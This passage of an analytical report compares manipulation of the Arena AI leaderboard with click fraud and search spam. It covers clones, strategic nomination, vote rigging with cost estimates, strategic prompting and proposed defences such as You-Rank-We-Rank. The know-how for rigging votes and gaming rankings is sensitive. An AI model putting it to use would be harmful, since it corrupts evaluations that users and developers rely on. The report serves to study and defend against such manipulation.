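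Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. Arena objected to an early figure of 8.8% for open models, since its own count was 40.9%. The figures differed mostly because the two sides defined open models differently. The revised paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight models, which anyone can download but under more restrictive licences, for a total of 38.6%.

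The researchers also found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. Arena promised to mark retired models clearly, and its current rules provide for a public list of them.

### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the score of every version that developers tested, with no option to withdraw one, and to limit how many a developer could test at once. They suggested a maximum of three.

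Arena chose to label scores instead. Until then, Arena had listed a privately tested model once the model had 2,000 votes, including votes from private testing, so its first public score could come entirely from the votes that had led its developer to choose it. In its reply, Arena promised to label such scores "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel.

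Arena's rules of 30 April 2026 go further by labelling the score of any privately tested model "preliminary" until it has enough fresh votes, however many versions its developer tried. But they no longer specify how many votes are enough, and they do not specify whether the private votes are then dropped from the calculation. Hays and colleagues note that private testing gives an advantage from luck unless the public ranking excludes all votes from that testing. Arena does sometimes discard older votes. In July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, and gave no reason.

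The rules let every developer test several versions of an unreleased model, within Arena's capacity. Only the developer sees the results, and it can withdraw a version at any time. But once Arena starts testing a publicly available model, nobody can stop the test, even if it is going badly, and Arena will publish the score. If a developer wants a model on the leaderboard shortly before its public release, it must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical.

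Arena has therefore dealt with much of the problem of lucky scores, but it has set no fixed limit on how many private versions a developer can test. It also does not require developers to disclose how many they tried, so a reader who sees a new model in first place still cannot tell how many versions its developer tested.

### Clones on the public leaderboard

A developer can also enter several copies of a model publicly and leave them all there. Hays and colleagues distinguish two effects. The "lottery ticket" effect is that each copy collects its own votes, which gives it a separate chance of a lucky score. The "new competitor" effect is that voters also compare every other model with the copy, which slightly changes all the scores and can help or hurt the developer.

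Because of the lottery ticket effect, entering more copies of a model always raises a developer's chance of coming first. If 20 developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 5% chance. If one of them enters five copies, there are 24 models, and its chance rises to 5/24, or 21%. In general, a developer with k copies against n − 1 rivals with one model each has a chance of k/(k + n − 1), which approaches 1 as k grows.

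Hays and colleagues prove that, with enough models and votes, the lottery ticket effect outweighs the new competitor effect if two conditions hold. The cloned model must have a real chance of coming first on some leaderboard its developer cares about, and there must be a real chance that none of the developer's models will. Their proof assumes that voters behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, so the weakness comes from the limited number of votes rather than from any flaw in that model.

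To estimate the gain in practice, they took the scores on several of Arena's leaderboards on 1 January 2026, treated them as the models' true strengths and simulated new votes. Some models gained seven or more places from a single clone. A model just below a cluster of close rivals can pass them all with a few extra points. The largest gains were on the leaderboards for coding, expert questions and longer conversations, where pairs of models had met fewer than 30 times on average. The gains were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, which has more votes, and almost disappeared for the very best and very worst models. A model that never falls below third place, for example, can gain two places at most.

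Clones also make the ranking less accurate for everyone, because they use up votes that could have gone to distinguishing other models.

Arena already lists some models more than once. On 27 July 2026, for instance, it added Claude Opus 5 to several leaderboards at two settings, "high" and "max", which control how much effort the model puts into an answer. This is useful because users can choose either setting and may want to know which is better. But two settings that perform almost equally well also give the developer two chances at a high rank.

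### You-Rank-We-Rank

Hays and colleagues doubt that detecting and removing clones would work as a defence, because a platform often cannot look inside a company's model, and a developer could change a copy slightly to make it look new. Their alternative, You-Rank-We-Rank, does not require the platform to know which models are clones.

Each developer first ranks its own models from best to worst. The platform then calculates Bradley-Terry scores as usual. If a model scores higher than one its developer ranked above it, the platform lowers its score to the lowest score among all the models its developer ranked above it.

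Suppose a developer enters two identical copies, X and Y, and ranks X first. If the votes give X 1490 points and Y 1505, the platform reduces Y to 1490. If X gets 1505 and Y gets 1490, both scores stand. In both cases the developer's best score is X's score, which it would have had without entering Y. The second copy would help only if the developer could predict which copy would score higher by luck.

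Hays and colleagues prove that, with enough models and votes, a developer can do almost no better than by entering each of its distinct models once. The possible gain shrinks with the square root of the number of votes per pair, so quadrupling the votes halves it. The guarantee holds however the developer ranks its own models. In their simulations, the average gain from cloning was close to zero, although a few models still rose by up to about two places through the new competitor effect. The method also made the overall ranking more accurate, unless developers were very bad at ranking their own models.

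The proof assumes that all models enter at the same time, that every pair receives the same number of votes, and that developers care only about coming first on one leaderboard or another. Simultaneous entry is the least realistic of these assumptions. Arena adds new models every week, so a developer could enter one clone, wait for its score, and then enter another and rank it above the first. The first clone's poor score would not limit the second's. The developer could repeat this until a clone got lucky, recovering the advantage that the method was supposed to remove.

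Developers might also submit a false order. Suppose a company has a closed model and a slightly weaker open-weight one, and only the open-weight model has a chance of winning its category. An honest ranking would put the closed model first, but an unlucky score for that model would then lower the open-weight model's position too. The company would do better to rank the open-weight model first. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the correction separately within each category, which removes the reason to lie but could put the same two models in different orders on different lists. Another variant ignores the developer's order whenever there are enough votes to separate two models clearly. Arena's rules of April 2026 include none of these methods.

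### Entering models that beat one's rivals

Strategic nomination exploits a different weakness, which does not depend on luck. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, trace this weakness to the similarity between Bradley-Terry scores and the Borda count, an election method. In a Borda count, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets a point for every candidate ranked below it. The candidate with the most points wins.

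When every pair of models meets equally often, Bradley-Terry scores produce the same ranking as a Borda count, which orders models by total wins. A model with a higher score then has more predicted wins, and the fit makes each model's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Hays and colleagues include a proof of this result, which comes from earlier work, and note that it may fail if some pairs meet more often than others. Arena gives less weight to frequently matched pairs, which should bring its ranking closer to a Borda count.

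When a leaderboard ranks models by total wins, a third model can change the order of two others. Suppose each pair of models meets 100 times, and B beats A 52 times, so B ranks first. Someone then enters model C, which loses to A 70 times and to B 60 times. A now has 48 + 70 = 118 wins and B has 52 + 60 = 112. A moves into first place, although voters still prefer B to A. Each further copy of C adds ten wins to A's lead.

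This example requires votes that do not fit the Bradley-Terry model. If a single number described each model's strength, B would be stronger than A and would also do better against C. But a model may be good at mathematics and poor at writing, for example, so it can do unusually well against some opponents. A developer that wants to promote A has to find one of those opponents.

Fleisig and colleagues tested the method on a public set of just over 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. For each model they wanted to promote, they searched the other models for the one whose copies would help it most. They added up to ten copies, with the same battle results as the original, and recalculated the ranking. The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to 4th, and most gains were one to seven places. Models just below a cluster of models with slightly higher scores were the easiest to move.

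These figures probably overstate what a developer could achieve on Arena today. Ten copies are a large addition to a field of 55 models, but the live text leaderboard has around 300 models and more than 5 million votes. Each simulated copy also reused the original's recorded results, including any luck in them, whereas a real copy would be judged by new voters. The researchers did not try the method on a live leaderboard, for ethical reasons.

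The researchers did find signs that ordinary entries already have a similar effect, even when nobody is cheating. Including or excluding one family of models, such as all the Claude models, moved some unrelated models up or down by one to four places. Part of this movement was random, since removing a family also removes many votes. But for 38% of the models, the presence of one other model gave a larger boost than the researchers could produce by removing the same number of battles at random.

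### Giving less weight to weak models

The simplest defence Fleisig and colleagues propose is to stop developers from entering many similar models at once. They also tested a scoring change based on a variant of the Borda count in which a voter's first choice gets 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. The Pacific island country of Nauru uses this system in its elections. Kiribati uses the ordinary Borda count in some of its elections, and political scientists have found that strategic nomination works there but seems much less effective in Nauru.

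To adapt this idea to a leaderboard, the researchers first rank the models by their win rates. A win by the model in place r then has a weight of

(1 − β) + β/r

With β = 0, all wins count equally, as they do now. With β = 1, a win by the tenth model counts a tenth as much as a win by the first. Copies of weak models therefore have less influence. These were the results for different values of β:

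| β | Largest gain (places) | Average gain (places) | Agreement with the ordinary ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 2.74 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 2.74 | 0.993 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 2.63 | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2.81 | 0.946 |
| 1 | 12 | 4.39 | 0.852 |

The last column is Kendall's tau, a standard measure that is 1 when two rankings are identical. Fleisig and colleagues preferred β = 0.75, which cut the largest gain from 15 places to 8 but slightly raised the average gain. It also reversed the order of about 40 of the 1,485 pairs of models when there was no manipulation. A value of 0.5 is arguably a better compromise, since it lowered both the largest and the average gain and reversed only about 19 pairs. With either value, the method limits extreme jumps but does little to prevent gains of two or three places, which are often what developers at the top are competing for.

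A rule about which models can enter may help more. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated and apparently later version of the rules, restricts the leaderboard to "first-party foundation models". This seems to prevent a developer from entering renamed copies of another company's open-weight model, but the developer could still enter several weak models of its own.

### How far this resembles a link farm

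Strategic nomination is the closest of these methods to a link farm. The nominated models, like boosting pages, are there to raise a target rather than to rank well themselves, and each additional copy widens the target's lead by a similar amount. But unlike a boosting page, which passes its score to the target automatically, a nominated model helps only if real voters prefer the target to it by a larger margin than they prefer the target's rivals to it.

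Clones and private versions only give the developer more chances of a good result, because they pass nothing to each other, and each extra chance soon adds little. Increasing the number of identical versions from 10 to 100, with 3,000 votes each, raises the average excess only from 10 points to 16, whereas ten times as many boosting pages give a link farm's target about ten times the score.

Entering many versions of a model is also harder than making many web pages. A developer needs Arena's permission for each entry, has to pay to run the model, and must wait for people to vote on it. A hundred versions with 3,000 votes each would need at least 150,000 battles, even if they only played each other. Arena also knows which company submitted each version, whereas Google usually had to work out who was behind a network of sites.

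## How was click fraud detected, and how much was missed?

Clicks are even easier to fake than web pages, and search engines have had to deal with fake clicks on both advertisements and ordinary results. Most documented cases involve advertisements, because advertisers pay for each click. Search engines also use clicks on ordinary results to judge which pages people find useful, so website owners have a reason to fake those too.

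### Paying by the click

In pay-per-click advertising, a business chooses which searches its advertisement will appear beside and sets the most it will pay for a click. Google began charging this way in February 2002. Tuzhilin's *The Lane's Gifts v. Google Report* gives the example of an accounting firm that pays up to $10 a click for the search "tax return" and at most $100 a day. If every click costs the full $10, a rival can use up the firm's daily budget by clicking ten times in the morning. The firm loses $100, and its advertisement disappears until the next day. The rival then has less competition, so its own advertisement may move up the page and cost less per click.

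The other classic fraud became possible in March 2003, when Google started placing ads on other people's websites and sharing the income with the owners, whom it calls publishers. Suppose a click costs the advertiser $2 and the publisher gets half. A blogger who clicks 50 times on ads on their own blog earns $50 and costs the advertisers $100. Tuzhilin considered dishonest publishers a more serious problem for Google than spiteful rivals, and found that most invalid clicks on publishers' sites came from small ones such as blogs.

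Lane's Gifts and Collectibles, an Arkansas gift shop, sued Google, Yahoo and several other companies in February 2005, saying they had charged it for clicks that did not come from customers. Boulton (2006), in *Gift Shop Takes Google For $90M*, reported a year later that Google was close to settling for $90 million. Lawyers for some other advertisers objected that this would cover only 0.5% of the damages. Cutts, in *Independent report on invalid clicks released*, quotes a reply in a court document that the damages would then be $18 billion, more than all the revenue Google had ever received. The two sides could disagree this widely because nobody knew how many of the clicks were false.

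The settlement required Google to let an outside expert examine its detection methods, according to ClickZ's *Google's Click-Fraud Efforts Deemed 'Reasonable'*. The expert, Alexander Tuzhilin, was a professor of information systems at New York University who had also consulted for Click Forensics, which sold click fraud detection. He visited Google three times, interviewed more than a dozen employees and read internal documents. His July 2006 report is still one of the most detailed public accounts of how a search engine looks for false clicks.

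### Filters, alerts and investigators

Google calls the clicks it will not charge for "invalid" rather than "fraudulent" because some are innocent. For example, many people double-click on everything out of habit.

Its software first discarded employees' test clicks and unreadable records. A series of filters then checked every remaining click soon after it arrived. Most filters applied simple rules written by engineers, such as ignoring the second click of a double-click. Some also looked for anomalies, such as one person clicking 100 times in a week on an advertisement that normally gets four clicks a week. Advertisers never paid for clicks that the filters removed.

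Other programs searched for more complicated patterns over longer periods. The filters had missed a loosely coordinated attack on an advertiser from many internet addresses, but one of these programs found it. The programs alerted staff instead of deleting clicks, so engineers could set them to respond to weaker evidence. A separate program looked for dishonest publishers and could close an account, send a warning or refer the case to an investigator.

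About two dozen employees investigated the alerts and advertisers' complaints. When they could not decide whether clicks were valid, Google credited the advertiser. When Google closed a publisher's account, it credited advertisers for every click on that site over a certain period, including the genuine ones. Engineers also studied the clicks that the filters had missed to write new filters.

This system took years to build. Google started with three filters in February 2002 and added no more until the summer of 2003. It charged advertisers for both clicks of a double-click until March 2005, and Tuzhilin could not see why it had taken so long to stop. The change noticeably reduced Google's revenue. A search engine has a conflict of interest because it makes money from every false click it fails to remove. Tuzhilin found that, apart from the double-click decision and one minor case, engineers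 set the filters without pressure from the business side. He also argued that Google would lose far more if advertisers stopped trusting it than it could earn from false clicks.

### Why nobody could measure the error rate

Whether a click is invalid usually depends on why the person clicked, which Google often cannot find out. Tuzhilin describes someone who looks at an advertisement, leaves, and soon clicks on it again to make sure they missed nothing, though they hardly need the second look and do not care that the advertiser will pay for it. No software can determine whether that second click was made in good faith.

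Even the double-click rule requires engineers to choose an arbitrary time limit. A second click a quarter of a second after the first cannot reflect a new decision, but one ten seconds later may come from somebody comparing prices.

To calculate how often its filters were wrong, Google would have needed a large sample of clicks that it knew to be valid or invalid. Its staff told Tuzhilin that they could not collect an unbiased sample. He thought it would be difficult but possible, but without one he had to rely on indirect evidence.

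Older filters had already caught 97 to 98% of the clicks that a recently added filter caught. Tuzhilin took this as one sign that few invalid clicks were left to find. But filters that look for similar patterns will catch and miss the same clicks, so the overlap is weak evidence that they caught more unusual attacks.

Comparing sales was a better test because it did not depend on Google's ability to recognise false clicks. Advertisers made nearly as many sales per advertising dollar through other websites in Google's network as through Google's own site, where fraud was less common. However, Google could automatically reduce the price of some suspicious clicks, which would have made the two figures more alike even if many false clicks remained.

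Tuzhilin concluded that Google's efforts were reasonable and that its filters worked reasonably well, but the evidence was not strong enough to convince him, as a scientist, that the filters removed most invalid clicks.

### Clickbot.A

The filters worked best against crude attacks. In 2006 somebody tried a more careful attack with a botnet, a network of computers infected with software that lets an outsider control them. The botnet grew from about 100 machines in mid-May to more than 100,000 in mid-June, according to Daswani and Stoppelman's *The Anatomy of Clickbot.A*.

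The operator set up fake search engines and applied by hand for many accounts with small, real search engines that displayed Google's advertisements. An infected computer visited a fake search engine and followed one of its links through another site, which hid the visit's origin. The computer often arrived at one of the real search engines, where it clicked on a link at random. If the link was an advertisement, the advertiser paid Google, and Google paid a share to the small search engine, which passed part of that share to the operator.

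To avoid attention, the operator allowed each internet address only 20 clicks in total. Daswani and Stoppelman, who worked at Google, estimated the most that the attack could have cost. They assumed that one link in ten led to a page with Google advertisements, that the bot clicked on an advertisement half the time, and that a click cost 50 cents:

100,000 machines × 20 clicks × 0.1 × 0.5 × $0.50 = $50,000

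This averages one click on a Google advertisement per machine, so a rule against repeated clicks from the same computer would have been useless. But the operator could be paid only through the accounts, and their identification numbers appeared in the series of web requests that each click triggered. Google marked all the clicks that fitted the pattern as invalid, but kept the real cost of the attack confidential.

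### How much fraud did Google miss?

Google said in 2007 that it had discarded less than 10% of clicks as invalid in every quarter since 2002. Each percentage point cost it more than $100 million a year in revenue, according to a company statement that Brett_Tabke (2007) quoted in *Click Fraud*, a discussion on a forum for website owners. Google (2007) also reported that less than 0.02% of clicks were possible fraud that it found only after advertisers raised the issue.

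Out of a million clicks, Google discarded up to 100,000 and refunded fewer than 200 after complaints. Advertisers paid for nearly all the rest, and nobody knew how many of those were false. Out of My Gord's *The Elusive Click Fraud Issue* (2006) is sympathetic to Google but also notes that false clicks are never counted if they pass the filters and no advertiser challenges them.

Outside estimates were often higher. Fair Isaac, a company that sold fraud detection software, estimated in 2007 that 10 to 15% of clicks on Google's partner sites were fraudulent, but less than 1% of those beside search results. In an interview quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2007), Shuman Ghosemajumder, who led Google's work against click fraud, combined these into an overall rate of 5 to 7% and pointed out that Google was already discarding a similar share. The similar totals do not prove that these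 were mostly the same clicks, and Google's figure included innocent double-clicks.

Some consultants clearly overcounted. Google (2006) described a report that listed 1,278 fraudulent clicks when Google's records showed only 850 clicks in total. Software on an advertiser's site can make this mistake by counting a reloaded page as another click. In another case, 5.1% of the clicks reported as fraudulent led to a sale or another result the advertiser wanted, compared with 5.8% of all the advertiser's clicks. If false clicks never produce such a result and genuine ones do so at the usual rate, only about an eighth of the reported clicks could have been false. Google chose these examples to defend itself, but they show how unreliable an outside count could be.

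More recent estimates vary even more widely, partly because they measure different things. Imperva, which sells bot-blocking software, estimated in its 2025 *Bad Bot Report* that malicious bots produced 37% of all web traffic in 2024. That includes programs that copy prices or try stolen passwords, so it doesn't measure false clicks on ads. Juniper Research, which sells market forecasts, estimated that fraud took 22% of online advertising spending in 2023. That is a share of spending, not clicks, and it includes other frauds such as fake views. Companies that sell protection also benefit from high estimates of fraud, and Google from low ones.

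Estimates can differ enormously even for a single scheme. Between 2014 and 2016, a group led by Aleksandr Zhukov ran Methbot, which used 2,000 rented servers and 765,000 internet addresses to imitate people, mostly watching video advertisements. MediaPost's *'Methbot' Digital Ad Fraudster Gets 10-Year Prison Term* reports that this let the group sell $3 million to $5 million of advertising a day. The Justice Department's *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison* gives a total of just over $7 million, which the group would have reached in less than three days at that rate. The larger figure probably estimated the value of all the fake views, whereas prosecutors needed losses they could prove.

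### Paying for sales

Advertisers can avoid most of this uncertainty by paying only when a click leads to a sale. A false sale is expensive to arrange because somebody has to buy something. Actions that don't require a purchase, such as filling in a form or putting a product in a shopping basket, are easier to fake.

Search advertisers still pay per click, although when Tuzhilin wrote his report, Google was reportedly testing payment per action and some analysts expected it to replace payment per click. Google instead introduced tools that adjust the bid for each click to meet an advertiser's target cost per sale. If a certain kind of click seldom leads to a sale, the software bids less for it.

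### Clicks as votes for a page

Google also used clicks to rank advertisements. An advertisement's position depended on its bid multiplied by a quality score, and one of the main factors in that score was how often people clicked on the advertisement.

Google avoided confirming that clicks affected the ranking of ordinary results. Most of what outsiders now know about this comes from the antitrust case the US government brought against the company in 2020. Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, testified that the company was deliberately unclear about the role of clicks because it feared manipulation, according to Near Media's *Clicks Do Impact Rankings, TikTok-Google Search, Yelp Reviews Survey*. Google's internal 2018 presentation, *Ranking for Research*, told employees to discuss clicks in search only with people who needed to know. It described attempts to manipulate results as "continuous,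 sophisticated, and well-funded".

Evidence from the case shows that clicks were important. The Justice Department's notes, *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), list three basic signals of whether a page suits a query: the links to it, the words on it, and clicks. The click signal historically measured how long people stayed on a page before returning to the results. A system called Navboost counts clicks on each page for each query, separately by location and device type, using the latest 13 months of data. A court decision quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* compares this to more than 17 years of data at Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

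Even honest clicks can mislead because of position bias, the tendency of people to click on whatever is at the top. Suppose that, for equally good pages, 30% of people click on the first result and 15% on the second. If the page in first place gets 27% and the page below it gets 18%, the first gets more clicks but does worse than expected for its position, while the second does better. A search engine that compared only the raw click rates would keep the first page on top, where it would keep getting more clicks.

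Google made this mistake with an early signal that compared how often people saw a link with how often they clicked on it, according to the Justice Department's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025). An engineer later corrected the signal for the link's position. Arena's adjustment for voters who favour the answer on the left deals with a similar problem.

There is much less evidence about the effects of fake clicks on ordinary results. In the best-known test, in 2014, the search marketer Rand Fishkin asked his Twitter followers to search for "IMEC Lab" and click on a page from his blog. The page rose from seventh place to first within a few hours, after a couple of hundred people had responded. This was a single trial of an obscure search, with no comparison page, and the publicity could have affected the ranking in other ways. Several companies now sell clicks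 on search results, but most of the success stories come from the sellers.

A few hundred clicks would probably matter much less for a popular search, where Navboost has a long record of real clicks. Google also limits the damage by combining clicks with many other signals. Nayak said in the 2025 call that Google avoids simply predicting which result people will click on, because clicks are easily manipulated and a poor guide to whether users are satisfied.

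### What made click fraud manageable

Click fraud on advertisements is easier to fight because the person behind it usually wants to be paid, which requires an account and often a bank. Investigators could follow Clickbot.A's accounts, and in another advertising fraud case the US government recovered $15.1 million from Switzerland, according to the Justice Department's *United States Recovers Over $15 Million from Swiss Bank Accounts*. Payment trails are less useful against a rival who drains a competitor's budget, because the rival receives no payment.

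Advertisers also have a reason to check their bills and complain. Google's *Estimating invalid clicks* (2006) announced that advertisers would be able to see how many invalid clicks Google had removed from their accounts. They could also compare clicks with sales for some evidence of whether the visitors were real customers.

When Google missed a false click, it could refund the advertiser later. Tuzhilin thought this made it reasonable to fix filters after an attack, an approach that would be unacceptable against a computer virus, whose damage may be permanent. Daswani and Stoppelman suggested that a search engine might leave a click botnet running for a while to study it, as long as it could identify the clicks and credit the advertisers. But a refund doesn't undo all the damage, since the accounting firm would get its $100 back but not the customers it lost while its advertisement was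 missing.

Buying clicks to raise a page in the unpaid search results leaves much less to investigate than click fraud on ads does. The owners of sites that drop in the rankings have no bill to dispute and may never learn why they lost visitors. False votes on an arena are similar, because nobody is billed for a vote and no later sale shows whether the voter was sincere.

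## How many false votes would it take to move a model up?

False votes are harder to direct at a chosen target than false clicks. Someone who wants to drain a rival's advertising budget can search for the rival's ad and click on it. A voter on Arena cannot choose which two models will answer, and sees their names only after voting. To help one model, the voter has to keep submitting prompts until the software draws it, then recognise its answer and vote for it. Researchers have repeatedly found Arena's anonymity to be weak protection, so recognising the answer is easier than waiting for the right model, which takes much longer.

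### From second place to first

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, simulated this attack using 1,670,250 real votes. They had told Arena about the weakness in August 2024, and Arena's three founders became co-authors. The simulation added false votes and recalculated the scores after every 1,000 interactions, counting each prompt the attacker submitted as an interaction whether or not a vote followed. The researchers assumed that the attacker would recognise the target model 95% of the time and would vote only in battles that seemed to include it.

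Gemini 1.5 Pro needed 696 false votes to rise from second place to first, but the attacker needed about 45,000 interactions to get the chance to cast them. The leaderboard had 129 models. If the software draws two at random for each battle, any one model appears in about one battle in 65, or about 692 times in 45,000 interactions.

These are the figures for the four models just below the leader:

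| Model | Starting place | Existing votes | False votes to reach first | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 77,509 | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4 | 19,307 | 1,880 | 120,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |

Pushing the leader down to second place took 557 false votes, slightly fewer than raising the runner-up to first. Near the bottom of the leaderboard, where models had few votes, 381 false votes were enough to raise one model from 129th place to 125th.

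The 696 votes seem to include only battles that involved the target. In the other 44,300 battles, an attacker who was wrong 5% of the time would mistake another model for the target about 2,200 times and vote for it. Those votes would have little effect on the target's score, but they would give the platform more votes to be suspicious of.

A newly listed model is much easier to move up than an established one, because it has fewer votes. In the table for 16 to 22 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both had 1503 points, 24 behind the leader. If each wins half its battles against equally strong opponents, it would have to raise its win rate to about 53.5% to gain 24 points. Claude Fable 5.2, with 5,216 votes, would need about 390 extra wins, since (2,608 + 390)/(5,216 + 390) is 53.5%. Claude Opus 4.6, with 84,188 votes, would need about 6,200. The real figures would be somewhat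 higher, because leading models mostly meet weaker opponents and Arena filters out some votes. Arena also tends to show new models more often, so an attacker would not have to wait as long for one to appear.

### What the votes would cost

Huang, Nasr and colleagues express the cost of an attack as

total cost = (N/m, rounded up) × cost of one account + N × cost of one action + preparation

Here N is the number of actions (interactions or votes), and m is the number one account can take before the platform stops or suspects it. Preparation is the one-time expense of getting ready to recognise the target's answers.

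If the leaderboard has no defences, an attacker needs only one account and pays almost nothing per action, so nearly all the cost is preparation. The researchers estimate that preparation costs at most $440, or $2.20 for each of 200 prompts. If Arena rejected every previously used prompt, the attacker would have to prepare a new one for each interaction. Moving Gemini 1.5 Pro into first place would then cost $99,000 (45,000 interactions at $2.20 each), and moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet up from fifth would cost about $453,000.

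Buying accounts could add a little or a lot to this cost. For illustration, if each account cost $1 and allowed 100 interactions, the attacker would need 450 accounts, for $450. If each cost $5 and allowed only ten, the attacker would need 4,500 accounts, for $22,500.

An attack on Arena in early 2025 would probably have cost more than $440, because Arena already had bot detection and filtered some prompts, but less than $99,000, because it removes only some repeated prompts. Even $99,000 is a small sum for a company that spends millions training and launching a model, though it would deter most enthusiasts. Huang, Nasr and colleagues also point out that developers can recognise their own models far more easily than outsiders can. Developers, who have the strongest motive to cast false votes, would therefore pay the least to do so.

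### Votes in other models' battles

In the simulation, an attacker who votes only when the target model appears leaves about 98% of the battles unused. But the Bradley-Terry model fits all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can also change the target's rank. If the target is just behind a rival and the rival meets a weak model, a vote for the weak model lowers the rival's score, and the target may pass the rival without being in the battle.

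Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, tested how much vote rigging helps, using about 1.7 million past votes. With 20,000 battles, an attacker who voted only for the target model raised it by an average of 4 places, while one who used every battle raised it by about 10. Using every battle still gained at least 5 places when the target never appeared. Adding up to 100,000 votes from other users reduced the gains by only about one place.

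The targets in these tests started in about 92nd place on average, where a few points can move a model several places, so the results are weak evidence about the top of the leaderboard. The tests also assumed that the attacker knew which models were answering. In a more realistic trial with 25 models and about 23,000 votes, the average gain was 5 places for an attacker who had all the past votes, and 3 for one who had only the published scores.

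That difference is awkward for Arena. In the *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an older version of its rules, LMArena promised to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard from July 2025 so that anyone could reproduce the ranking. Those records would help an attacker choose which way to vote. But they also let outsiders look for suspicious votes, and an attacker can do a fair amount of damage without them.

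Fleisig and colleagues call this kind of attack strategic voting, after the practice in elections of misreporting a preference to help a favourite. They tested it on the same 55 models they used for strategic nomination. Calculating the best vote in every battle raised a model by up to 20 places, and 23 of the models rose by more than ten. A much simpler rule raised a model by up to 15 places. These attacks added up to 10,000 votes, but an attacker needed fewer than 2,000, or under 2% of the total, to gain two or three places.

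The number of false votes needed for a given gain grew roughly in proportion to the size of the data, which the researchers varied from a quarter of the original to double. For Arena's text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million votes, 2% would be more than 100,000. In the simulation by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, the 45,000 interactions were 2.7% of the votes, so the two estimates are closer than they first appear.

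### Honest votes on chosen prompts

A voter can also favour a model without misreporting a preference. Suppose a model is much better at Hungarian than its rivals. Somebody who submits only Hungarian prompts and always votes for the better answer will mostly vote for that model without having to recognise it. Fleisig and colleagues call this strategic prompting.

Researchers found the language in which each model ranked highest, then added up to 10,000 copies of recorded battles in that language. Reka Core rose from 33rd place to 18th with Hungarian prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 38th to 23rd with Croatian ones. Some models moved after 500 extra battles. When the researchers grouped prompts by traits such as creativity or mathematics instead of by language, models rose by up to 14 places. A model could rise by up to 45 places if its promoter also used strategic nomination.

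Luck probably explains a good part of the largest gains. The data covered about 40 languages, and the researchers considered every language with at least 20 battles. With so few battles in some languages, a model is likely to have an unusually good record in one of them by chance, and copying those battles hundreds of times gives that chance result more weight. Consistent with this, the researchers found that a small number of battles in the chosen language was the best predictor of a large gain. Using new Hungarian prompts instead of copied battles would produce new answers and new votes, and probably a smaller rise.

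As a defence, they suggest stratifying the prompts, which means sorting them into groups and controlling how much each group counts. Suppose a model wins 50% of its battles in English and 70% in Hungarian, and 5% of its battles are in Hungarian. Its overall win rate is 51%. If its supporters raise the Hungarian share to 20%, the win rate rises to 54%. If the leaderboard always gives Hungarian a weight of 5%, the win rate stays at 51% however many Hungarian prompts they add.

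Fleisig and colleagues propose giving the groups equal weight instead, but have not tested this. In the example, equal weights would put the model at 60%, because a language that few voters use would count as much as English. Each false vote in Hungarian would also affect the score far more, since a small number of votes would decide half of it. Fixed weights based on normal use seem safer, although someone would have to decide what normal use is. An attacker could also choose a category that the leaderboard does not track, such as questions about a particular hobby.

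They also outline a change to the Bradley-Terry model that would avoid fixed categories. It would measure how similar prompts and answers are, and each additional similar battle would count for less. They have not tested this either, and it could take a lot of computation.

Strategic prompting is also hard to forbid because legitimate votes can have the same effect on the ranking. If many Hungarian speakers came to Arena because a new model was the first to write good Hungarian, they would shift the ranking in the same way, and Arena is supposed to collect votes like theirs.

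### Careless voters

Arena does not pay its voters to judge carefully, and some may pick an answer arbitrarily just to see the models' names. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024), Zhao, Rush and Goyal replaced 10% of a set of 55,000 Arena votes with random ones. Of the three models they tracked, Llama 2 13B rose five places, Mistral 7B fell five, and Llama 2 7B did not move.

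Random votes pull every win rate towards 50%. If one vote in ten is random, a model that should win 60% of its battles wins 59%. This narrows the gaps between models but does not, on average, change their order. The five-place moves were mostly noise in a small data set, in which the three models together appeared in fewer than one battle in ten. On a leaderboard with millions of votes, most of this noise would cancel out. A bias that voters share, such as a preference for the answer on the left, does more harm because it does not cancel out, however many votes there are.

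Careless votes are hard to remove because they look like honest disagreement. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to judge answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear instructions and unlimited time. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, their agreement ranged from −12 to 27. A filter that discarded votes that differed from other people's would have removed many of these careful judgments. Zhao and colleagues think careless voters may be easier to identify than careless votes, because people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better overall.

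A newer kind of careless judge asks an AI model which answer is better. This is mainly a risk where people are paid for each judgment. In a small 2023 experiment, researchers at the Swiss university EPFL estimated that 33 to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, had used a language model to write summaries they were supposed to write themselves. Arena's ordinary voters are unpaid and have less reason to do this, but anyone who hired people to vote could easily get AI judgments instead. If many of those people consulted the same model, their votes would reflect its biases, and their errors would add up like those of voters who favour the left-hand answer.

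### How two votes changed the leader

Even a few bad votes can matter when the top models' scores are close. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. Removing just two of 57,477 Arena votes moved the lead from one version of GPT-4 to another.

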